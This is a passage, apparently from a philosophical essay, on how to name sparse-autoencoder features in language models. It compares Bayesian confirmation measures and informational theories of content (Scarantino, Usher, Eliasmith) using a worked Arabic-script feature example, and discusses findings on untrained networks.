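| Difference | 0.752 | 0.93 | 0.0495 | B |
| Log-ratio | 6.57 bits | 4.29 bits | 6.64 bits | C |
| Likelihood ratio | 393 | 931 | 105 | B |
| Mutual information | 0.054 bits | 0.042 bits | 0.003 bits | A |

All five are calculations from the same counts, yet each candidate comes first on at least one of them.

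### Where the disagreement comes from

The log-ratio also equals log2 [P(S | H) / P(S)], as we saw with Skyrms's vector. P(S) is 1% for every candidate, so the log-ratio ranks the candidates by the share of their tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 100% for C, 95% for A and 19.6% for B. This ranking favors rare conditions, because a narrow enough condition can easily reach 100%. A condition that covered only a single active token would score 6.64 bits, the same as C.

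The probability given the signal has the opposite bias and favors the broadest condition, as we saw when we counted the feature's mistakes.

The difference measure partly corrects this, since a condition that covers every token scores 0. But adding a group of tokens to a condition raises the score whenever the group makes up a larger share of active tokens than of all tokens. Non-Latin scripts other than Arabic make up 22% of active tokens and 4.2% of all tokens, so adding them to A raises the difference by 0.178, from 0.752 to 0.93. B therefore scores higher than A even though the feature is inactive on almost 95% of the tokens we added.

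B has the highest likelihood ratio because the feature is rarely active outside it. The feature is active on about 0.24% of tokens outside A but only 0.02% of tokens outside B, a drop by a factor of more than 11. The rate inside the condition falls only by a factor of about 5, from 95% for A to 19.6% for B.

To see why mutual information is highest for A, we can look at the four contributions separately.

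| Contribution in bits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, condition holds | +0.0499 | +0.0421 | +0.0033 |
| Active, condition fails | −0.0049 | −0.0011 | −0.0007 |
| Inactive, condition holds | −0.0017 | −0.0121 | 0 |
| Inactive, condition fails | +0.0109 | +0.0135 | +0.0007 |
| Total | 0.0542 | 0.0424 | 0.0033 |

C has the largest log-ratio but contributes little because it applies to only 0.05% of tokens. Most of B's shortfall comes from the third row, because the feature is inactive on 40,200 of the 50,000 non-Latin tokens. A, the name a human reader would probably choose, ranks first on only one of the five measures, mutual information.

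That result depends on the domain. In the mostly English fine-tuning data considered earlier, B's total is very slightly higher than A's (about 0.00109 bits compared with 0.00108). Mutual information also ignores the direction of a correlation. A feature that was active exactly when ours is inactive would have the same mutual information with Arabic script, although its activity would be a sign that the text was not Arabic. Anyone who uses mutual information to name a feature needs to check separately that the feature's activity raises the condition's probability.

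### The debate over measures of confirmation

Philosophers have argued about such measures for decades in *confirmation theory*, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, Fitelson (1999) pointed out that Bayesians were using several measures that can rank the same cases differently, and that many of their arguments depended on which measure they used.

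In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) collected eight measures and made up four pairs of evidence and hypothesis that the measures rank in eight different orders. In one pair, the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.02 to 0.32. In another, it raises it from 0.70 to 0.98. The differences are similar, 0.30 and 0.28, and so are the likelihood ratios, about 23 and 21. But the log-ratio is 4 bits for the first pair and only about 0.5 for the second. The second pair ranks higher if we instead measure how much of the remaining distance to certainty the evidence covered, which is 31% for the first pair and 93% for the second.

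If we apply their eight measures to our feature, B comes first on five, C on three, and A on none.

Peter Milne argued in 1996 that the log-ratio is the one true measure of confirmation because it alone satisfies five conditions, one of which is that evidence supports two hypotheses equally if they make the evidence equally probable. This condition is awkward for features. Arabic script and the news site make our feature's activity equally probable, so the activity would have to support both equally.

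*Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (Huber 2008) shows that Milne's result depends on how he wrote his conditions. Milne compares the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its probability overall. Huber compares it instead with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, and an almost identical proof then makes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the only correct measure. On this measure Arabic script and the news site no longer tie, since their likelihood ratios are 393 and about 298. Huber concludes that we can read such proofs as descriptions of what each measure focuses on, but that they do not establish which one we ought to use.

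In a later paper, *Information, Confirmation, and Conditionals*, Milne (2014) connects confirmation with the amount of information a proposition would add to what we already know. He measures this amount by the proportion of open possibilities that the proposition rules out, and notes that the two most common scales are −log P and 1 − P. Evidence favors a hypothesis if, once we have the evidence, the hypothesis would rule out a smaller proportion of the open possibilities than before.

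The log-ratio and the difference both measure how much less there is left to learn about H once we know the feature is active, but on different scales. On the logarithmic scale, learning that a random token is in Arabic script would add 6.97 bits, but only 0.40 if we already know the feature is active. The log-ratio is the reduction, 6.57 bits. On the other scale, the amount left to learn falls from 0.992 to 0.24, and the difference measure is that reduction, 0.752.

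Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, tried to eliminate measures with simple examples. Suppose someone draws a card from a full deck. Learning that it is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades. A good measure should therefore give different scores when we swap evidence and hypothesis. The difference measure does, with scores of 1/2 and 1/52. The log-ratio is 1 bit in both directions, because each fact doubles the probability of the other, so Eells and Fitelson reject it.

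The same card example counts against the version of the difference measure that subtracts P(H | not-S). Learning that the card is *not* the seven of spades lowers the probability that it is black only from 50% to about 49%. But on that version, this is as strong evidence against the card's being black as learning that it is the seven of spades is for it.

Eells and Fitelson also suggest, more tentatively, that evidence should count for a hypothesis exactly as much as it counts against its negation. The log-ratio fails this test too, because the feature's activity supports "Arabic" by 6.57 bits but counts against "not Arabic" by only 2.05 bits. Of the five measures they compared, only the difference measure and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio passed all their tests.

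Crupi and colleagues found neither of these satisfactory and proposed a measure they call Z. When evidence raises a probability, Z is the difference divided by the largest increase that was possible:

Z = [P(H | S) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]

When evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis H, the measure Z divides the change by P(H) instead of by 1 − P(H). Z is 1 if the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 if it refutes it, and 0 if it makes no difference.

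Their argument treats confirmation as an extension of deductive logic. A proof should count as stronger support than anything short of a proof. Of their original eight measures, only the one equivalent to the likelihood ratio meets this requirement, and Z meets it too. They also require a measure to have the same symmetries as proof and refutation. A jack must be a face card, but a face card need not be a jack, so support shouldn't always be equal in both directions. But an ace can't be a face card or vice versa, so evidence *against* a hypothesis should be equally strong in both directions. Z is the only measure they know of that meets this symmetry requirement.

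They also compared the measures with people's judgments, using data from an earlier experiment of their own. The 26 participants knew that one of two urns had been chosen at random, but not which one. One urn held 30 black and 10 white balls, and the other held 15 black and 25 white. After each of ten draws, participants judged how strongly the result affected each hypothesis about which urn it was. Z had an average correlation of about 0.76 with their judgments for the first urn and 0.78 for the second. The likelihood ratio measure had correlations of 0.74 and 0.75, and its difference from Z was not statistically reliable for the first urn. The ratio P(H | S) / P(H), without the logarithm, had lower correlations of 0.62 and 0.56.

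This is some evidence about how people judge support, but it doesn't help much with naming a feature. Both urns started with a probability of one half, but the measures disagree about our feature largely because some candidates are much rarer than others.

### Scarantino's argument for the log-ratio

Scarantino chose the log-ratio because of a problem he found in Dretske's work. Dretske wanted to use Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure the information that one signal carries about one state. He started with the state's *surprisal*, −log2 of its probability, and subtracted the uncertainty that remains about the source after the signal. But Scarantino points out that this remaining uncertainty is an average over all the states, so Dretske subtracts the same number whichever state he is considering.

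The problem appears in Dretske's own example, in which a signal makes one of four equally probable states much more likely. Each state has a surprisal of 2 bits before the signal, and the uncertainty remaining afterward is about 1.04 bits. Dretske's formula subtracts the second figure from the first, so it gives about 0.96 bits for every state, including the three that became less probable. The log-ratio is negative for those three.

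Scarantino gives two reasons for using the log-ratio. Its average is Shannon's mutual information, and it is one of the measures that Bayesians already accept. It also satisfies Fitelson's requirement that a measure be positive when evidence raises a probability, negative when evidence lowers it, and zero otherwise. He draws this conclusion only "provisionally" and doesn't elaborate, but the caution is appropriate because several other measures satisfy the same requirement. He calls the log-ratio only one of the viable measures.

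The connection with Shannon is a good reason to prefer the log-ratio to Dretske's formula. It is a weaker reason to rank candidates by log-ratio, because mutual information is an average of log-ratios and can rank the candidates differently. In our example, C has the highest log-ratio but the lowest mutual information of the three. Scarantino doesn't need a ranking, since his definition of content includes every state's log-ratio and final probability.

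### From hypotheses to features

Some of these arguments apply to features better than others, and Eells and Fitelson's objection to the log-ratio applies quite well. Because the log-ratio is the same in both directions, its ranking of A, B and C is also a ranking of how well each condition predicts the feature's activity. C comes first because every Arabic sports report activates the feature. But someone naming a feature usually wants to know how well its activity predicts the condition, and only 5% of active tokens are in Arabic sports reports.

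The objection has less force if we only want to know how closely the activity and the condition are associated. Eells and Fitelson themselves suggest that symmetry may be desirable in a measure of mutual dependence, and they think Carnap intended one of his measures that way. Mutual information is also symmetric, which seems harmless for this purpose.

The argument from deductive logic applies much less well. Suppose that all 10,000 active tokens come from documents of more than 100 words, as do 90% of all tokens. The feature's activity then guarantees that the document is long, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and Z is 1. Both measures therefore rank "long document" above Arabic script and non-Latin script. This ranking is reasonable if we are asking which hypothesis the evidence proves, but it is a poor way to name a feature, since nine out of ten random tokens would fit the name. "Long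 document" scores only 0.1 on the difference measure and about 0.0015 bits on mutual information, both well below the scores for A.

I see no argument for treating one measure as correct for every signal, and Huber's view that the choice depends on our aims seems right for features too. Someone deciding whether to treat an active token as Arabic needs the probability that it is Arabic given the signal, calculated for the text at hand. Someone who wants to apply results from one body of text to another may prefer the likelihood ratio, because multiplying the condition's prior odds in the new text by this ratio gives its odds when the feature is active. This works only if the feature's activation rate when the condition holds is the same in both texts, and so is its rate when the condition doesn't hold.

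The choice also matters much less when we start with a condition and look for a feature that indicates it. P(H) is then the same for every feature we compare, so the difference, the log-ratio and the likelihood ratio all rise with P(H | S), and all four measures rank the features in the same order. Mutual information can give a different order because it also depends on how often each feature is active. A feature active on just ten tokens, all of them Arabic, would score higher than ours on the other four measures, but its mutual information with Arabic script would be only about 0.00007 bits.

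## Do these accounts let a signal carry information about almost everything?

The five measures compared three candidates that someone had already chosen, but the feature's activity carries information about far more conditions than anyone would consider as names for it. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries incremental information about a condition whenever it changes the condition's probability, however slightly. Very few conditions have exactly the same probability with a signal as without it, so almost every condition satisfies this definition, which makes it trivial. We can call this the *trivialization problem*.

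### How the contents multiply

The feature is active on 1% of all tokens, so its activity leaves a condition's probability unchanged only if the feature is active on exactly 1% of the condition's tokens. This is impossible for a condition that covers 1,050 tokens, because 1% of 1,050 is 10.5. If tokens are independent, an unrelated condition that covers 1,000 tokens has only about a one in eight chance of including exactly 10 tokens on which the feature is active. For an unrelated condition that covers 100,000 tokens, the chance of an exact match is about 1.3%.

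These mismatches are in a sample, and using chances instead of frequencies would remove the accidental ones. But the chances will seldom be exactly equal either, because text is full of real connections. Scripts go with languages, languages with countries, and countries with currencies, sports and public holidays.

Counting only increases in probability rules out half of all conditions, but a signal still carries information on almost every subject. If a signal lowers the probability of a condition, it raises the probability of the condition's negation by the same amount. So unless the signal and the condition are exactly independent, the signal carries positive information about either the condition or its negation.

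Stegmann raises a more familiar form of the problem. The vervets' eagle call makes it more likely that an eagle is approaching, but also that a feathered animal or a two-eyed object is approaching, and that other monkeys are running into the bushes. The ethologists Seyfarth and Cheney describe the call as carrying information only about the approach of an eagle or aerial predator. If by information they meant only probability raising, they should have listed the other facts too.

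Information spreads in this way from a signal's obvious target to many of the things that correlate with it. Let S be the feature's activity, A Arabic script and D some further condition. If S bears on D only through A, so that S makes no difference to D once we know whether the token is Arabic, then

P(D | S) − P(D) = [P(D | A) − P(D | not-A)] × [P(A | S) − P(A)].

When both factors on the right are positive, S raises the probability of D. Suppose that 2% of Arabic tokens come from documents that mention Cairo, compared with 0.1% of other tokens. The feature's activity then raises the probability that a token comes from such a document from about 0.12% to 1.5%. S doesn't automatically raise the probability of D when the two are connected in some other way. For example, the 400 Arabic tokens on which the feature is inactive are all in Arabic script, but the feature's activity lowers the probability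 that a token is one of them to zero.

We can also make up conditions, such as "Arabic script or the word 'banana'". If the data contain 100 tokens of "banana", none of which activates the feature, then the feature's activity raises the probability of this condition from 0.81% to 76%, a log-ratio of 6.55 bits, compared with 6.57 for Arabic script alone. We could add any 751,999 tokens that don't activate the feature to Arabic script, or any smaller number, and the activity would still raise the probability of the resulting condition. We can call a condition *gerrymandered* if it joins unrelated parts like this or leaves out arbitrary ones.

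Gerrymandering also occurs outside philosophers' examples, because the features themselves can have odd boundaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describe a problem called feature absorption. Everything about India is also about Asia, so an autoencoder that has to keep few features active can activate one feature instead of two on text about India by learning a feature for India and another for "Asia except India". Similarly, a feature for tokens that start with S may be active on 95% of them but miss an arbitrary 5%, which other features cover.

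Our feature is also inactive on 5% of Arabic tokens. If we remove those 400 tokens from "Arabic script", the remaining category still has a probability of 76% when the feature is active, and it does better than "Arabic script" on each of the other four measures in the last section.

### When a broader condition fails

If carrying information means raising probability, a signal can carry information about a condition without carrying information about everything that condition entails. Any token in an Arabic-script sports report is also in "an Arabic-script sports report or Latin script", but the Arabic-script feature's activity raises the probability of the first condition and lowers the probability of the second.

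| Condition | Before | Given that the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-script sports report | 0.05% | 5% |
| Arabic-script sports report or Latin script | 95.05% | 7% |
| Neither of these | 4.95% | 93% |

The signal raises the broader condition's probability by 4.95 percentage points through sports reports but lowers it by 93 points through Latin script. The failure comes from comparing the new probability with the old one. The probability given the signal, called overall support, can't fall when we broaden a condition, and here it rises from 5% to 7%. Dretske's requirement that this probability be 1 avoids the failure, with one exception: a signal can't carry information about a consequence that was already certain.

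This makes it hard to regard the conditions that pass the test as contents in the ordinary sense. Someone who believes that a token is in an Arabic-script sports report is committed to the claim that it is either in such a report or in Latin script. The feature's activity raises the probability that the belief is true but greatly lowers the probability of the claim it commits them to.

Shea's 2007 wording, on which a signal carries the information *that* a condition obtains, has a worse result. The network's response to Arabic script explains the increases in both the first and third rows of the table. The feature's activity therefore carries the information that the token is in an Arabic-script sports report, and also the incompatible information that it is in neither such a report nor Latin script.

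Scarantino's account avoids the contradiction, because an Arabic-script sports report can become a hundred times more probable and still be improbable. On his view, the activity carries a set of facts about probabilities, all of which can be true together. But "Arabic-script sports report" then labels one entry in that set. People usually expect a feature's name to give a content that a token could fit or fail to fit, and this label doesn't.

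### Features in untrained networks

An account with non-trivial content should also assign contents less freely to an untrained network than to a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without also replacing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. They also used the models as they were before training.

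They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model read passages on which the feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. A language model then used that explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. The feature's score measured how accurate these judgments were.

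In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped. A control version that kept its trained weights but received a new random embedding every time a token occurred scored close to chance. Two occurrences of the same word therefore had nothing in common at its input. The result was less clear in small models, where the untrained versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

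The features themselves differed, though. In the untrained networks, they tended to be active on one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens. The language model's explanations of the features also weren't always good. One feature in an untrained network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the model explained it as nouns for those who possess or have authority over something.

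Features of this kind are unsurprising in an untrained network, because its weights are random but fixed, so the same token tends to produce similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues also point out that if the input x is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which is a sum of equally few directions. An autoencoder can therefore find at the output some of the structure already in the input. Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can also make activations sparser, but didn't determine which effect mattered more.

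Features in an untrained network do carry natural information. When one is active on "papers", its activity raises the probability of that token because the network's weights are fixed, so both Scarantino's account and Shea's definition give it content. A good score in the experiment requires a short description that predicts the feature's activity, which is much more than probability raising requires. Even by this stricter standard, the untrained networks did about as well as trained ones in many settings. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores of this kind don't show what training adds, not that it adds nothing.

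Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a measurement that does separate trained from untrained networks. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random numbers each autoencoder started from. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although explanations of the features could still score highly.

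This is good evidence that the two kinds of network differ, but it is about which directions an autoencoder finds, not what their activity indicates. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder can still be a perfect sign of "papers", and a stable Arabic feature still raises the probability of "Arabic script or 'banana'".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. That version's features averaged an explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because a direction can still learn a lot by moving up to 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When they froze the encoder at random values,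 which largely fixes what makes each feature active, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

A different result from the same experiments bears more directly on trivialization. The researchers picked the single feature that best matched a given concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and used it to predict the concept. With the frozen encoder, accuracy was 65%, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can inflate such results, because among tens of thousands of features some will correlate with a concept by chance. We saw earlier that one feature will match some of 10,000 unrelated conditions by luck, and the same is true when we start with one condition and search through 73,728 features. (Probes raise a similar worry, which is why researchers compare them with control tasks.)

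Small gaps between explanation scores are hard to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested how much the scores depend on the choice of text, the examples drawn from it, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. Such choices dominated the variance in scores.

### Can we filter the conditions?

Setting a minimum strength removes many of the weakest correlations. If we require a signal to make a condition more probable than before and more probable than not, we exclude both Arabic-script sports reports and documents that mention Cairo. But "Arabic script" without its 400 inactive tokens does at least as well as "Arabic script" on all five measures, so no minimum on any of them can exclude it and still keep "Arabic script".

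Requiring a minimum probability can also favor the untrained network. If a feature in that network is active only on the token "papers", the probability of that token when the feature is active is 1. When our feature is active, the probability of Arabic script is 0.76. If we raise the minimum to 0.9, the untrained network's feature keeps its content, while ours loses "Arabic script" but keeps "non-Latin script".

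Shea's requirement of a reason excludes lucky matches, including those found by searching a large dictionary. It doesn't exclude the feathered animal or the two-eyed object, since the approaching eagle explains both. It also doesn't exclude "Arabic script or 'banana'", because the network's response to Arabic script is a sufficient reason for the increase. The untrained networks show that random weights can also be a reason.

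Restricting the list of candidate conditions helps more. Skyrms's content vector already requires a list of states, and we could leave "Arabic script or 'banana'" off it. It is harder to give a general reason for excluding that condition. "Non-Latin script" also groups things with little in common, such as Arabic, Greek and Chinese writing, and seems acceptable mainly because English has a short phrase for it. If features can have gerrymandered boundaries, as absorption suggests, a list of tidy conditions may also leave out the condition that best fits a feature.

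Even a restricted list of possible contents would include "eagle", "feathered animal" and "two-eyed object". The choice of list would also largely determine whether an untrained network's features count as having contents. Plenty of them will if the list includes individual tokens. If it includes only subjects and meanings that many different words can express, trained networks should do better than untrained ones, judging by the variety of tokens that Heap and colleagues found in trained networks' later layers. I think a restricted list is the most useful of these filters, but much of the answer depends on what the researcher puts on it.

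A strength threshold, a reason and a list each test conditions one at a time, so several can pass. Two other remedies select among the conditions that remain. One takes the condition the signal depends on most strongly, and the other looks at how an animal or network uses the signal.

### Information as raw material

Defenders of these accounts can reply that the abundance is harmless, because natural information is only the raw material for representation. As Stegmann reads Shea's 2007 theory, a signal carries information about every state whose probability it raises (for a reason), and natural selection for its use turns information into representational content. On this view, it doesn't matter that the eagle call carries information about two-eyed objects, as long as it doesn't represent them.

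Scientists may draw a similar distinction. A bee's dance makes it more likely that there is food in a certain place and that worker bees will soon leave for it, but ethologists count only the food's location as the dance's information. Stegmann suggests that they may be separating the information a signal carries from the information it conveys to a receiver, or using "information" only for correlations that explain something.

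A referee of his paper went further and suggested that ethologists, if asked, might accept that alarm calls carry all this varied information. Stegmann doubts it, because ethologists often use "information" for the content of the mental representation that a call produces in its hearer. He also thinks asking them would be a poor test, because they rarely discuss the concept in depth and might agree to any clear and plausible account of it.

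The reply seems right as a defense of natural information. Nobody thinks it's a problem that tree rings carry information about rainfall as well as age, or that the tree never had to learn anything. But accepting the reply means that a feature's carrying information about Arabic script is no reason to prefer the name "Arabic script", because the feature also carries information about "non-Latin script" and "Arabic script or 'banana'". It also means that a feature could carry this information in a network that has learned nothing. Anyone who uses the name to describe what training produced therefore needs further evidence.

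Natural information still limits what a signal can represent. If a signal can represent only conditions whose probability it raises, our feature's activity can't represent Latin script, however the network uses it. A signal can't raise the probability of both a condition and its negation, so this limit always excludes at least one of the two. A theory of representation is still needed to choose among the conditions that remain.

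## Can the strongest statistical dependence fix a single content?

The Arabic-script feature's activity raises the probability of countless conditions. Several theorists have proposed that a state represents only the condition with which it has the strongest statistical connection.

In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) describes the cornerstone of Dan Lloyd's version as the supposition that a state r represents the event with the highest probability given r. Taken alone, this supposition has the bias toward broad conditions already noted, so it selects B (non-Latin script) over A (Arabic script) and C (Arabic-script sports reports).

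### Usher's two comparisons

In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Marius Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which may not include the object that caused it on a particular occasion. He clarifies the technical sense of "most likely" in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), explaining that we should compare different objects for one mental state by how probable the state is given each object, and different mental states for one object by how probable the object is given each state.

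Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write this as a definition. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other object Sⱼ, and

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ.

In their example, one group of neurons responds to dogs and another to mammals in general. Even if dogs trigger the mammal neurons better than any other animal does, those neurons don't represent dogs, because a dog is more probable when the dog neurons are active than when the mammal neurons are.

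Usher derives both comparisons from mutual information calculated for one state and one object at a time. This quantity is the log-ratio from the earlier sections, not the average that we have been calling mutual information.

According to Artiga and Sebastián, Robert Rupert's best-test theory (1999) uses only the first comparison. On this theory, a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it.

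### Eliasmith's hypothesis and the possibility of error

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proposed that the content of neural responses depends on the causally related events with which the responses have the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". In a handbook chapter, Eliasmith (2005) used this rule to pick out a state's *referent*, the thing to which the state ascribes properties, and added that the referent must not fall under the "computational description", the account of how the system itself works. The causal requirement excludes coincidences, such as a clock in one city striking twelve whenever someone in another city goes to lunch.

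The strongest dependence leaves room for mistakes because it is measured over many occasions. Suppose a cat seen in poor light triggers someone's "dog" state. The cat caused the state this time, but dogs remain its strongest correlate over all conditions, so the person has mistaken a cat for a dog. Eliasmith also gives the example of the blowfly's H1 neuron, whose firing depends most on horizontal velocity in the visual field. Lights that flash in quick succession can create an illusion of movement and make the neuron fire. According to Eliasmith, it then wrongly indicates a velocity.

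Mistakes can even outnumber correct responses. Eliasmith considers a bird that often raises a false alarm about cats. If cats are present on 1% of occasions, and the bird's "cat" state is active on 90% of those and 20% of the others, then only about 4% of the state's activations occur when a cat is present. But the state's activity makes a cat about 4.3 times as probable as before and makes the absence of a cat slightly less probable, so the state still represents cats. Eliasmith proves that this holds whenever the state is more probable with a cat than without one, however rare cats are.

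### Which candidate wins?

Usher's first comparison ranks A, B and C by the share of their tokens on which the feature is active. This gives the same order as the log-ratio, so it also selects C. Eliasmith's theory is harder to apply because he defines mutual information both for pairs of events and as an average. He says that content depends on a neuron's whole pattern of responses rather than on a single response, which suggests using the average, and the average selects A. But his proof about false alarms uses the ratio for particular events, which would select C.

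| Theory | Quantity it maximizes | What it compares | Winner among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | Probability of the condition given the feature's activity | Events | B (98%) |
| Usher, first comparison | Share of the condition's tokens on which the feature is active | Kinds the network knows | C (100%) |
| Usher, second comparison | Probability of the condition given the state | The network's own states | Depends on the other states |
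| Rupert | Share of the condition's tokens on which the feature is active | Natural kinds | C, if it is a natural kind |
| Eliasmith | Mutual information, read as an average | Causes outside the network | A (0.054 bits) |

A narrower condition ties with C on Usher's first comparison. The feature is active on every token in an Arabic-script sports report, so it is also active on every token in an Arabic-script football report, and both conditions score 100%. Usher's definition requires the represented condition to score higher than every other, so the feature represents neither.

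We could avoid this by leaving such narrow conditions off the list. In his comment on Ryder, Usher compares a kind only with others "known by the network". If those don't include sports reports or football reports, A beats B and wins. But we can't find out which kinds to include without already knowing what the network's states represent, which is what the theory was supposed to determine.

The second comparison can leave a feature with no content. Suppose the network has another feature that is active only on Arabic-script sports reports. The probability of a sports report is 100% given that feature's activity but only 5% given ours. Our feature therefore can't represent C, and it can't represent A or B either, because C ranked above them on the first comparison.

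A's top score on the average measure also depends on which candidates we list. The feature is active on 2,400 tokens outside Arabic script. If we add those tokens to A, the enlarged condition scores about 0.078 bits, well above A's 0.054. This is the old *disjunction problem*. If cats sometimes trigger the "dog" state, why doesn't the state mean "dog, or cat in poor light"? Eliasmith replies that the dependence must hold under all stimulus conditions, so we can't test a candidate that itself specifies particular conditions.

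This reply works fairly well for vision, where distance and lighting are clearly different from the animal. In a text model, it is much less clear what corresponds to lighting. If Greek words activate our feature only when they follow Arabic ones, we could treat the Arabic words as conditions and call the activations mistakes, but we could just as well treat the Arabic words as part of what the feature detects.

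Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory does not rely on a maximum. As Usher describes it, brain cells learn to respond to sources of correlated properties, and together they form a model that mirrors the structure of the environment. Evolution gave these cells the function of making reliable predictions, and a cell represents the kind that explains why its predictions are reliable. This seems to give a reason to reject B, because Arabic words share letters, grammar and vocabulary that help predict one another, while Arabic, Greek and Chinese writing have much less in common. C is harder to reject, since sports reports also have a characteristic vocabulary.

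Usher argues that the appeal to evolution is unnecessary, because the same cell could have learned to respond to a different kind and would still have made predictions. He thinks current correlations fix the content. He cites experiments in which neurons in monkeys first responded to cats, then to a different property after the task changed. On his view, those neurons now represent the new property. Likewise, if fine-tuning changed our feature's responses, its content would change too, whatever had shaped it during pretraining.

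### Mimics

Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (2018) that correlational theories obviously allow some error. Artiga and Sebastián accept this but argue that theories based on a maximum still cannot allow for some common, systematic mistakes.

Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has a brain state that makes it avoid bees, and that bees and droneflies each trigger this state 60% of the time. Bees don't trigger the state more often than droneflies do, so on Usher's definition it doesn't represent bees. If bees evolved to look less like typical bees, droneflies would trigger the state more often than bees, and the definition would say it represents droneflies. But the predator avoids these insects because bees are dangerous. If the state meant "dronefly",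 it would be hard to explain why the predator refuses harmless food.

Artiga and Sebastián add that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal represents. This is true of average mutual information. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 insects are bees and 60 are droneflies, that each kind triggers the state 60% of the time, and that no other insect triggers it. The state then has about 0.067 bits of mutual information with bees and 0.108 with droneflies. With 60 bees and 40 droneflies, the figures would be reversed. Usher's first comparison avoids this objection because the 60% rates don't depend on how many of each insect there are, but it leaves bees and droneflies tied.

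Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result in a case about mating. If a female's mental state correlates better with males of another species than with males of her own, perhaps it represents those other males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this would make it hard to explain her behavior and why the mechanism behind it exists. The predator's state could instead represent anything that looks like a bee. They answer that people can think about bees, and not just about things that look like bees, even if most of the insects they call bees are droneflies.

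Eliasmith could reply differently, using his example of a person who can't tell dogs from cats and calls them all dogs. When a cat triggers this person's "dog" state, it is a mistake by the standards of people who can tell the two apart, but not by the person's own standards. Likewise, when we say that our feature is active by mistake on Hebrew text, we may be relying only on our own classification of scripts.

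### Contents too near the input

For neural networks, the most important objection is that a state may depend most strongly on something closer to it than what it represents. Artiga and Sebastián use the example of neurons in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that usually responds to faces. A face affects these neurons only by way of light and earlier visual neurons, so they will normally depend more strongly on those earlier neurons than on faces. A rule that selects the strongest dependence would then imply that they represent other neurons. If we exclude neurons, the strongest dependence might be on a pattern of light, or on "something that looks like a face".

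There is a general mathematical reason for this. Suppose a distant cause X affects a state R only through a nearer cause N, so that X tells us nothing more about R once we know N. Then

I(X; R) ≤ I(N; R),

where I is mutual information. Each step in a causal chain can lose information about what came before, but it can't add any.

Eliasmith recognized part of the problem. When someone reaches for a pen, one group of neurons predicts the feedback that the arm will send to the brain. Those neurons may depend most on the feedback, but he wants them to represent the position of the arm. He therefore excludes causes whose connection with the neural state is part of the brain's computation. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations as operations on representations. On that definition, we would need to know what counts as a representation before we could apply the exclusion.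 They also point out that the exclusion doesn't rule out light, which is outside the brain.

Eliasmith separately considered why a "dog" state represents a dog and not the photons that have bounced off one. Part of his answer is that the dog is much simpler to specify than the right set of photons. Dogs also have a sound, a smell and a feel, so photons explain only some of what the state depends on. And people use the state to ascribe properties that make sense only for dogs, such as being vicious. These are good reasons for choosing the dog, but they rely on simplicity and use, not on the strength of the dependence.

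Facts about the world can affect a language model's features only through the tokens the model reads. If a feature's activity depends only on which vocabulary item the current token is, we can list the items that activate it. If our Arabic-script feature is of this kind, the condition "the token is on the list" holds for exactly the 10,000 tokens on which the feature is active. This condition has about 0.081 bits of mutual information with the feature's activity, compared with 0.054 for Arabic script. No condition can have more, because 0.081 bits is our total uncertainty about whether the feature is active.

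Most features in later layers presumably depend on the surrounding text as well as the current token. A trained network normally produces the same activations whenever it receives the same sequence, so whether the text so far is one of the sequences that activate a feature matches that feature's activity perfectly. No fact about the bridge, the author or the football match behind the text can match it better.

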